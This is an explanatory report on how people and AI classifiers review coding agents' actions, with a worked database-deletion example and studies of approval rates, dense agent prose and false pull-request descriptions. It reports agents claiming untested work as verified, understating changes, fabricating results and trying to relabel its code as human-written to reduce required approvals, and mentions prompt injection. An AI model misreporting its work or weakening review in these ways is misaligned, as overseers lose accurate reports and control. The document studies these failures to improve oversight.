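# Reviewing AI agents' actions when they are described in technical language the reviewer cannot check

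## What does a reviewer see when an agent asks to act, and what counts as a mistake?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or changing database records. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define agents as systems that combine large language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command the model writes and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session can repeat this loop hundreds of times, on the user's machine and with the user's privileges.

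A wrong command can destroy data or leak passwords, so most harnesses can stop before an action and ask a reviewer to allow it. A reviewer is the person or AI system that must approve, reject or later audit what the agent does. The reviewer usually sees the action itself, in some technical notation, and the agent's account of it, which is anything the agent writes about the action, such as a request, justification or summary. The reviewer needs to know the action's effect, meaning what it changes in the world, but neither the notation nor the account is guaranteed to reveal that effect.

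### What is on the screen

An approval prompt lets the reviewer accept or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Settings determine when it appears. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox that limits what it can access and an approval policy that sets when it must stop and ask. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where an agent may edit files in the user's project without asking, but must always ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because such a write could loosen the agent's own permissions.

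Approval prompts vary widely in how much they show the reviewer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products, of which 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. The barest prompts amount to "Allow this action?" with no context. Many show the raw command, which a technical user can judge but most others can't. Some add a plan, a note on the risk, or a diff (a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after the change). The more detailed prompts are mostly for file edits and whole plans, while the everyday prompt for a single command is often one line of raw text.

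*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a friendlier display, with a plain-language summary, buttons to approve, reject or modify, and a panel that opens to show the agent's reasons. But the agent may write that summary itself. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the request has fields for the command, a description and a time limit, and the model supplies all three, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The readable description next to a command is therefore still the agent's own account rather than an independent translation.

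Reviewers also can't tell much about a command from how it looks. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt for replacing one word in one file, in which the reviewer was shown a chained script with an existence check, an error message, a substitution and a search. They worry more about commands that look routine, such as `python3 setup.py`, where approval authorizes whatever code the script contains.

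Reviewers can also see an agent's work later, in a pull request or an audit log. A pull request is a proposed code change, submitted with a written description for review before it joins the shared code. The reviewer, often a colleague, sees the description and then the diff, file by file. An audit log is a record of what the agent did, in order. It often includes the model's stated reasoning alongside the commands, and readers may check one against the other. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and one described eyeballing the agent's work to see that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This check can reveal a mismatch between what the agent said and what it did, but it misses any mistake that both share.

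The reviewer may also be another AI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI has a separate agent review requests to leave the sandbox. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in an "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. That model may not see what a person would. In the design described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own prose.

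### A deletion in three layers

Take an invented case. A small museum keeps its visitors and donors in a database. The database has become slow, and the office manager asks an agent to speed it up. A prompt appears with this account:

> Routine maintenance: prune stale rows from customers and vacuum to reclaim dead tuples.

Below it is the literal command:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_booking < '2025-12-01';
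VACUUM customers;
```

The action deletes all 4,200 customers whose last booking is more than about a year old. When the database deletes a customer, it also deletes that customer's donation records, so the museum loses 310 records that it must keep for the tax authority.

The account is partly true. Dead tuples are the remains of deleted rows that still take up disk space, and vacuuming them away is routine. But "stale" implies that a person who has not booked for a year no longer matters, and nobody at the museum has made that judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives deleting rows from a production database (one in live use) as its example of a 7 on a scale of harm from 0 to 10.

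The office manager, who has never written a database command, can check whether she asked for anything to be deleted and whether there is a backup. She can also read the word DELETE in the command, but she can't tell whether it would remove leftover data or people's records.

A programmer can read the command. The first line removes customers by date, and a careful programmer would want to know how many it would remove before going further. But the rule about donations is in the table definitions, not the command, so a programmer who doesn't look there will read both lines correctly and still misjudge their effect.

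A database specialist knows to check whether the deletion also removes rows from related tables. She can run it as a trial, count the rows in those tables before and after, and then reverse it. She has to do the count herself because a common system such as PostgreSQL reports only the rows removed from the table named in the command. An audit log that kept the command and that number would show 4,200 deleted rows but not the donations deleted with them.

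Even so, the specialist may not know that the museum needs its donation records, though the office manager does. Judging this one prompt therefore requires knowledge from at least two people, and the person with the least technical skill holds an essential part of it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the general point with a smaller case, in which the safety of deleting all the temporary files in a project depends on how the user works and cannot be judged from the command's form alone.

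### How the reviewer goes wrong

Suppose the office manager clicks "yes". She may not have read the prompt closely enough to judge it (inattention). She may have read it, stopped at "dead tuples", and approved without knowing what would happen (incomprehension). Or she may have taken "stale rows" to mean duplicates and approved, wrongly confident that she understood. The programmer who overlooks the donations makes this last mistake too, in a way that requires some expertise.

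An approval looks the same whether the reviewer was inattentive, didn't understand the request, or misunderstood it. To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask her straight afterwards what the action will change and how sure she is. An inattentive reviewer can't describe the request. One who didn't understand it can repeat its words but can't explain its effect, and will usually admit this if asked. One who misunderstood it gives a definite but wrong answer. These problems need different remedies. Fewer prompts may help a tired reviewer, but they won't help one who lacks the knowledge to understand the request. An expert on call is useful to a reviewer who knows she doesn't understand, but a confident reviewer has no reason to call.

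There are traces of all three among people who work with agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim and 20.6% that they approve by default. In the full sample, 73.0% believed they fully understood the agent's behaviour, but 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. Those figures measure belief, and Salerno and colleagues warn that people tend to overrate their understanding. Almost half of their interviewees described their own understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

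The causes can also combine. Among the risks of manual approval, Trębacz and colleagues list users who approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, which they attribute to lack of expertise, fatigue or both. Two of the developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues were paying attention but lacked expertise. One said they usually have to trust the model with an unfamiliar code library, which amounts to admitting that they don't understand the code. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." It is hard for an outsider, and possibly for the developer too, to tell whether the developer understood the code or only felt that they did.

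### Why the account misleads

The museum's prompt could have come about in several ways. It may be honest but dense, since "prune stale rows" is ordinary technical language and a specialist would have asked the right question at once. It may repeat the agent's own error, if the model wrote it on the false assumption that old customer rows have nothing attached to them. It may also be deliberately deceptive. Someone who wanted the donation trail gone could have planted an instruction in a document that the agent read, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent would then be passing on that person's lie. In principle, the deception could also start with the model.

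Anthropic's article on auto mode has a related list of reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake about how far the damage would reach, prompt injection, and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. The company wrote that it did not currently see such misaligned models in practice. The list classifies reasons for actions, and these don't correspond exactly to errors in an agent's account of what it will do. For example, an overeager agent can describe its next action accurately and still go beyond what the user wanted.

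Identifying the origin of a given text is harder than listing the possible origins. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents damaging or exposing files. Among the reports where they could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologized in 21%, and did what they call lying in 11%, for instance by producing fake test results. People post such reports because something went wrong, so these percentages can't be generalized to ordinary use. A fabricated result also doesn't establish intent by itself. In one report, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. It could have written the same sentence by mistake or to hide the loss.

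The donations are lost whether the account was dense, mistaken or deceptive, so the difference matters little to the reviewer at the prompt, but it does affect the choice of remedy. Plainer wording fixes a dense account but not a mistaken one, because a second explanation can rest on the same false assumption as the first. If the account is deceptive, plainer wording might even make things worse.

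### Counting the mistakes

An action counts as harmful here if the person responsible would have refused it had she known what it would change. This doesn't depend on whether the agent described the action accurately. A reviewer can approve a harmful action that the agent described correctly, and can refuse a harmless one because the description was confusing. Refusing a harmless action is also a mistake, but it normally wastes time rather than causing data loss.

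The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that the reviewer rejects. The false acceptance rate, which Anthropic calls the false-negative rate, is the share of those items that the reviewer accepts, so it equals one minus the catch rate. False trust is the share of all accepted items that are wrong.

None of these can be determined from the approval rate, the share of all prompts that the reviewer accepts. In an example with invented numbers, five reviewers each review the same 1,000 prompts, of which 5 are harmful.

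| Reviewer | Harmful refused (of 5) | Harmless refused (of 995) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False acceptance rate | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.50% |
| B | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% | 100% | 0.52% |
| D | 2 | 28 | 97% | 40% | 60% | 0.31% |
| E | 5 | 25 | 97% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

B approves almost everything and makes no mistakes. C, D and E share an approval rate of 97%, and between them they cover the whole range from catching nothing to catching everything. The reason is plain arithmetic. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses, then

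approval rate = 1 − 0.005*c* − 0.995*f*.

Raising *c* from zero to one changes the approval rate by half a percentage point. Almost all the other variation comes from *f*, so when harm is rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often people refuse harmless items. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its prompts, but most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so that figure alone can't distinguish C from E. To measure the catch rate, someone has to know which items were harmful, either by planting them or by checking the effects afterwards.

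False trust can also mislead, because it depends on how common harmful items are as well as on the reviewer's skill. Reviewer A catches nothing but has a false trust of only 0.5%, because there was so little harm to accept. A second reviewer accepts every harmless item and 60% of the harmful ones, so her catch rate is 40%. In an experiment where half of the 1,000 items are harmful, she accepts 800 items, of which 300 are harmful, a false trust of 37.5%. With the same skill at work, where 5 in 1,000 prompts are harmful, she accepts 998, of which 3 are harmful, a false trust of 0.3%.

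## How hard are agents' accounts to follow, and how often are they wrong?

The museum and its prompt are fictional, but agents do write in that style. During a coding session, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". This is good news, because "red" is programmers' slang for a failing test, and a test meant to expose a bug should fail on the original code, which still contains it. A reader who doesn't know the slang, or knows only that red means failure, could easily conclude that the work had gone wrong.

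In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) quote that sentence as one of many examples. They counted how often models use constructions that slow readers down.

### Constructions that slow readers down

Clark and colleagues collected 120 casual chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 short persuasive essays from 14 models. In the coding sessions, nine models at or near the frontier each looked for bugs in five real code repositories and fixed them. Another model played the repository's owner, who wasn't an expert on the code and asked for plain explanations. The researchers analysed only the last text the model wrote before handing back to the user, which is the part a reviewer would read. They also replaced each file name and code snippet with a placeholder, so their figures cover the surrounding prose but not the difficulty of the code and file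 names themselves.

| Construction | Example from a model | Why it slows readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "verified red" | People read predictable words faster |
| Related words far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader must remember "guitar" until "teaches" arrives |
| Clauses that omit "that" | "the papercut people feel day-to-day" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks where the clause begins |
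| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |
| Nouns turned into verbs | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Things doing what only living beings do | "is_file() swallows that and returns False" | The reader expects a living subject and has to reinterpret |

The evidence linking these constructions to difficulty comes from earlier psycholinguistic experiments that measured reading times, eye movements or brain responses. Clark and colleagues did not test readers themselves, so they know how often models use the constructions but not whether anyone misunderstood a reply because of them. People who read more slowly may still understand everything if they take the time.

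All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word pairs than human writers did, and more inanimate subjects with verbs that call for living ones. For these two features, the human writing was 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Adults who write change descriptions for a living might also use rarer word pairs than these students. In conversation, most of the nine models also placed related words farther apart, stacked more nouns and omitted "that" more often than people did.

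The second comparison doesn't depend on choosing the right humans to compare with. The researchers used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which produces a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have used a more ordinary wording. For almost all the frontier models, rare word pairs became less frequent. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" mostly became rarer too, while clauses with "that" became more common.

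Translation software tends towards common phrasing, though, and would probably make a good human stylist's prose more ordinary too. Every model's text went through the same software, so the differences between models are stronger evidence than the drop itself. Text from the small Llama models hardly changed. Olmo, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in three versions. The effect was smallest in the version trained only to predict text, larger in the one that follows instructions, and largest in the one that reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning version resembled the frontier models despite its size, which suggests that later stages of training matter more than scale.

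The trend isn't inevitable either, since Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. The difference was statistically clear in eight of them. The study covers only English, with five coding sessions per model, and doesn't include any GPT-6 model or Claude Fable 5.1.

This style was less common in the essays, which answered a single request, than in the chats and coding sessions. Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression. If they are right, agents that work through hundreds of steps are especially prone to it.

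### How a length penalty changes grammar

To explain why models that learned from human text write less like humans, Clark and colleagues point to training in mathematics and coding, where a program checks the answer and nobody has to understand the explanation. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once, and both conditions favour saying more in fewer words.

One experiment tested part of this idea on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Each event allowed two wordings, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The model earned one point for a correct sentence in the right format and lost λ points for every token (a word or part of a word). A second setting, β, penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior.

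For two correct sentences that differ in length by Δ tokens, the ideal result of this training is

log(odds of the short version after training) = log(odds before training) + λΔ/β.

Suppose the original model wrote both versions equally often, and leaving out "that" saves one token. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.04, the odds of the short version rise by a factor of *e*^2.5, or about 12, so the ideal model would write it 92% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it would do so 56% of the time. A small penalty per token can therefore produce a strong habit if little keeps the model close to its original behavior.

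In the actual runs, the preference for short versions grew as λ rose. With β at zero, the model omitted "that" more than 98% of the time under every penalty tested. People, by contrast, are more likely to include the word before something hard to predict, where it helps the reader most. The omission also spread to phrases outside the training task, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted towards the shorter form ("the old house's roof" rather than "the roof of the old house"), and only with β at zero.

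So a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for terse prose. It is unclear whether such penalties explain the style of commercial models, because outsiders can't observe their training and human feedback has tended to reward longer answers. Omitting "that" is also a much milder change than writing "verified red".

### What developers report about their models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety and capability report on two versions of one model, describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The model writes this text for itself as it works. An auditor may read it, but a reviewer who faces an approval prompt often won't see it.

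The model's reasoning was rarely almost completely illegible. The worst cases came from a card puzzle during training. The model began in ordinary language but, in most long attempts, slid into strings of card names, arrows, skull emojis and invented terms. It typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or answered a person, so illegible reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to an illegible account.

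But people who tried the model before its release found its writing dense and hard to follow in places, and said it volunteered less explanation of what it was doing. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, lists what can go wrong after many steps: "dense arrow-chain shorthand", deep technical detail, overly technical phrasing, and references to reasoning that the user never saw. Anthropic suggests telling the model to write its final summary for someone who saw none of the work and doesn't share the vocabulary it built up along the way.

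Reviewers can't look up that private vocabulary as they can ordinary jargon. The museum's office manager could look up "dead tuples" or ask a database specialist, but neither of them could look up a label that the agent invented an hour earlier.

Agents' accounts show signs of improvement since the summer. Besides the lower scores for Opus 5.5, testers at Every, which makes a document editor and reviews new models, found Claude Fable 5.1's explanations easier to follow than Fable 5's. This is one team's impression, and they noted that the model still routinely wrote more than they had asked for.

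### Putting a number on legibility

Legibility is how well a given reader can follow a text and check its steps. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring it by having a language model read another model's reasoning and mark it from 0 to 4. A 0 means the text is gibberish or in a different language from the question, a 2 means some parts make sense and others don't, and a 4 means the user could easily follow all of it.

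To check the rater, the researchers made legible reasoning harder to follow, for instance by encoding it or replacing words with nonsense, and the marks fell to half the maximum or less. They then scored the reasoning of five models from 2025 on hard benchmark problems, and the models' average marks ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum. These models predate the ones that drew complaints in 2026, and the scores cover reasoning on problems the models had solved, not agents' accounts of their actions. The rater was also a language model, which may be able to follow compressed text that a person could not.

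The rubric's standard for the reader's knowledge is also fairly low. The reader it describes has the user's command of the language, and the user's expertise counts only toward a separate score for missing steps. It isn't obvious how to score "vacuum to reclaim dead tuples", because the phrase is grammatical English that the office manager can't use.

The rubric also does not measure accuracy. Emmons and colleagues allow a full mark for confused or mistaken reasoning, as long as the reader can follow it.

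### Descriptions that don't match the code

Pull requests are a good place to count false accounts, because anyone can compare the written description with the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 of them, which five coding agents had submitted to popular public projects. At that scale they couldn't read every change, so they scored the match with a formula:

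match = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

Scope compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. File types records whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, changed. Task type compares the wording with the pull request's label, such as bug fix or new feature. The researchers flagged the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents.

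| Agent | Pull requests | Share flagged | Accepted, if flagged | Accepted, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Some of these groups are tiny. The figure for Claude Code rests on two flagged pull requests.

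The overall 1.7% is also rough. Two of the researchers judged 600 pull requests by hand. They found that 74% of the ones the formula had flagged were clear mismatches (its precision), and that it had flagged only 55% of all the clear mismatches (its recall). If these rates hold for the whole collection, about 301 of the 406 flagged pull requests were clear mismatches. Those 301 would be 55% of all clear mismatches, which puts the total at about 550, or 2.4% of all pull requests.

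Even this correction assumes that the formula misses the same share of mismatches everywhere, and the 600 pull requests weren't a random sample, because Gong and colleagues spread them across agents, task types and score ranges. The published rates are consistent with a sample containing about 42 clear mismatches, of which the formula flagged 23 and missed 19. If the unflagged pull requests in that sample were typical of all the unflagged ones, the true rate would be between 4% and 5%. Neither estimate includes partial mismatches, which the researchers counted as matches for this purpose.

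The formula is also better suited to some mismatches than others. Suppose a pull request is described as deleting duplicate customers, but its code deletes every customer who hasn't booked for a year. It could still score close to 1, because the description is a suitable length, its wording fits the label, and the right kind of file changed. Someone has to understand the code to catch this mismatch.

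The researchers classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions they had judged to partly or wholly mismatch the code. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes that it hadn't made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it supplied only generic or placeholder text. Copilot's mismatches were mostly claims of changes it hadn't made (74.0%), while Cursor's were most often understatements of what the code did (52.8%). An understated change may be more dangerous for a reviewer than a false claim, because nothing in the description prompts her to look for it.

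### Do reviewers notice the mismatch?

The people who run these projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. There are several reasons to doubt that this difference means reviewers notice most false descriptions.

First, Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only eight of those 234. Without Copilot, projects accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20.

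Many of the flagged cases were probably also easy to spot. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether the diff is empty, whether the description is too short for the amount of code, and whether it contains leftovers such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer needs no technical knowledge to reject an empty change. Flagged pull requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments than others, perhaps because people closed many of them at a glance. However, these three checks would not catch the customer deletion described above.

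Reviewers who rejected a change may not have noticed its description. They may have rejected the code because it was bad, or accepted good code despite a bad description. The link between mismatch and rejection held when the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they didn't establish that one caused the other. The 28.3% is therefore not a false acceptance rate for harmful changes.

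### Work reported as tested or healthy

Pull requests leave out much of what agents tell people during a job, such as whether a test passed or a service is running normally. For the June system card, Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model and had Claude search the transcripts for clear mistakes. In 41 transcripts, the agent stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in three it invented important details.

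In one case, an employee launched a change to a live service and asked the agent to watch for problems. The agent reported "no error signal at all", but it had searched for only one error name while 77,000 errors accumulated under another. It then underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20 at first, and blamed the launch for an alert that had gone off beforehand until the employee questioned this. Near the end, the agent wrote that its "prose kept compressing away the load-bearing detail". A model's explanation of its own mistakes is weak evidence of their cause, but the agent's initial report did leave out that it had searched for only one error name.

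In another case, an employee asked an agent to rebuild a revenue report. The agent said the new version was "verified end-to-end", but it had only inspected the pieces and had never run the whole report. When the employee ran it, it failed immediately. A third agent, looking for bugs in a store for passwords and access keys, wrote that one customer's requests could end up using another customer's keys. It had opened a test session to investigate this but had done nothing in it, and it had no proof when the employee asked for some.

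Some of these mistakes take more knowledge to find than others. Anyone could have found that the revenue report was broken by running it. Questioning the error count or the security finding required the employee to know what real evidence would look like. Someone like the museum's office manager would have had little reason to doubt either.

Anthropic also describes a case in which an agent's false account would have weakened review. A pull request needed two approvals because an agent had written the code. The agent followed a note in its own memory files and tried to relabel the work as the human's, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval, but a permission check stopped it.

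Anthropic chose its examples partly for their severity, but milder versions also appeared in ordinary work. In a session that Anthropic picked as typical and judged largely successful, the agent described a pull request as "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed since that run. The agent ran the final version only after the user insisted.

The counts come from an AI's search, which presumably found mistakes more easily when they left a trace in the transcript. A false claim that nobody questioned may have left little to notice. Some false claims are also very hard for a person to check by reading. In a separate review of internal use, Anthropic found that the agent had once invented the result of a checksum comparison, which tests whether a downloaded file is genuine. Security-related fabrications of this kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

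### A test of honest summaries

Anthropic also tests honesty in code summaries. It shows the model a record of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or a missing feature, as if the model had done the work. It then asks for a status report or a pull request description. Some requests are neutral and others begin with praise. The summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failures.

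Anthropic chose records in which the original model had misled the user, so the test is harder than ordinary work. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better than most of them, though slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reads Anthropic's chart as showing rates of 4.6% for Mythos 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The records were shorter than real sessions with similar failures, and the model was summarizing work it hadn't done. Anthropic trusts the test to rank models but doesn't present the percentages as rates for everyday use.

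A summary can pass such a test and still play down a problem. In a related test, an existing script treated two people of unknown age as zero years old, which distorted the averages. Opus 4.8 corrected the error and told the user. Mythos 5 also mentioned it, but called it a "convention" and left it in place. In another test, the model came across leaked answers to the problem it was solving. Even when explicitly told to report leaks, it failed to in about a quarter of cases.

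Better instructions may make agents less likely to report progress they haven't made. In its guide for developers, Anthropic recommends telling the model to check each claim against the recorded results of its actions. The company says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its own tests, but gives no figures.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. It also reports that the model is more willing than other recent Claude models to state something it knows to be false when a developer's instructions call for it and the harm seems low.

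## How often do people approve a dangerous command put in front of them?

In a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026, reviewers stopped dangerous actions about one time in seven when the agent's account of the action was dense or false.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

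The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, and approved the other 910. With a sample this large, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic compared the testers with the classifier behind auto mode, a second model that reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed.

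| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than six. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize as dangerous, or less clearly dangerous than Anthropic intended.

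Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study. Without those figures, the classifier's catch rate is hard to interpret, because a reviewer that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command. Some of the testers' refusals may also have been unrelated to the danger. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary use, and if the testers refused at that rate regardless of content, about 32 of their 143 refusals would have happened even if the commands had been harmless.

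### Would people do better at their own work?

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Developers say the stakes affect how careful they are. Of the 107 practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked about permission requests, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers may therefore have a lower catch rate than people protecting their own code. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

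It is also unclear how much the testers knew. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while the caption on Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or say whether a description written by an agent appeared beside them, so the study can't show how much the wording of a description contributed to the approvals.

Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans. A low catch rate for humans and a high catch rate for the classifier both supported that decision. Anthropic also built the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the researchers chose test commands from those categories, the classifier would do better on them than on commands whose harm depends on something only the user knows.

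Still, these biases would have to be very large for the human result to be reassuring. If people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own projects, they would still approve about 59% of them. Anthropic continues to recommend that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which makes sense only if users read those requests much more closely than the testers read theirs.

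### Tired, or unable to tell?

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. People don't forget what commands do partway through a session, so the decline suggests they were paying less attention. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in its March article on auto mode. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

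Another possible reason for the decline is that testers who got through more than 50 prompts were fast clickers from the start. Anthropic could rule this out by assigning the position of the dangerous prompt at random and comparing similar testers, but Anthropic doesn't say in its article how it chose the position.

The low starting rate is harder to interpret. A simple model splits the catch rate into two parts:

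catch rate = *a* × *k*,

where *a* is the share of testers who read the prompt closely enough to judge it, and *k* is the share of those readers who recognize the danger and refuse. If *k* stays constant, a fall from 17% to 5% means that close reading fell by about 70%. But the model doesn't reveal how many people were reading at the start. Perhaps all of them read the early prompts and only 17% recognized the danger. Perhaps only 17% read them, and every one of those readers refused. Any combination in between that multiplies to 17% fits equally well.

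Testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands near the beginning of the session, too early for fatigue from the session to be the cause. Some may have had a habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, and some may not have understood the commands. Others may have understood them but approved because the computer wasn't theirs. Questioning the testers immediately afterwards could have distinguished these groups.

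### What people understand when they do look

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) measured users' attention to app permissions separately from their understanding of them. At the time, Android phones listed the permissions an app requested just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel.

In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to exaggerate such habits, so the researchers also watched 24 users install an app, without mentioning security. Four (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten knew the permissions list existed but didn't look, and ten didn't know about it.

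Survey respondents then answered questions about what various permissions would allow an app to do. Of the 302 who answered three questions each, eight (2.6%) got all three right. Across all the questions, 21% of answers were correct, though an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. At least one correct option appeared in 53% of answers.

Respondents who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation scored only modestly higher than the rest, at 30.3% against 18.6%. In interviews, the researchers largely removed inattention as a cause by asking 25 users to read aloud the permissions of an app they had recently used and explain each one. On average, the users explained 39% correctly, and a quarter of the time they couldn't explain the permission at all. One participant knew what the permissions meant only "in terms of the face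 value of the words".

Simple wording caused some of the mistakes. Android grouped its permissions under large, nontechnical headings and listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money". About 32% of respondents understood the heading but wrongly concluded from it that the permission let an app charge purchases to their credit card. Only slightly more, 35%, knew that it let the app place calls.

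These were ordinary phone users, who presumably knew less about Android permissions than professional testers know about shell commands. We therefore can't take a value of *k* for Anthropic's testers from this study. It does show that reviewers can do badly even when they have to read every line.

### Experiments with more frequent harm

Two experiments from 2026 tested how often people approve agents' actions under easier conditions. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers through social media. Each reviewed 12 requests, six of them harmful, from an agent handling email, documents or purchases. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the harmful requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. They took a median of 16 seconds per decision, which suggests most were doing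 more than clicking, but they answered only 57.1% of the comprehension questions correctly.

Another group saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and the relevant earlier steps. They approved 24.2% of the harmful requests and answered 81.7% of the comprehension questions correctly. The fuller display seems to have helped by improving their understanding, but it may also have made them pay more attention, since their decisions took about twice as long. The size of the difference is also uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

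In two-thirds of the harmful requests, the harm depended on earlier steps that the bare prompt did not show. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks normal, but the agent built the file from raw invoices after the user told it to send only totals. Even an expert who read the prompt with full attention could miss this.

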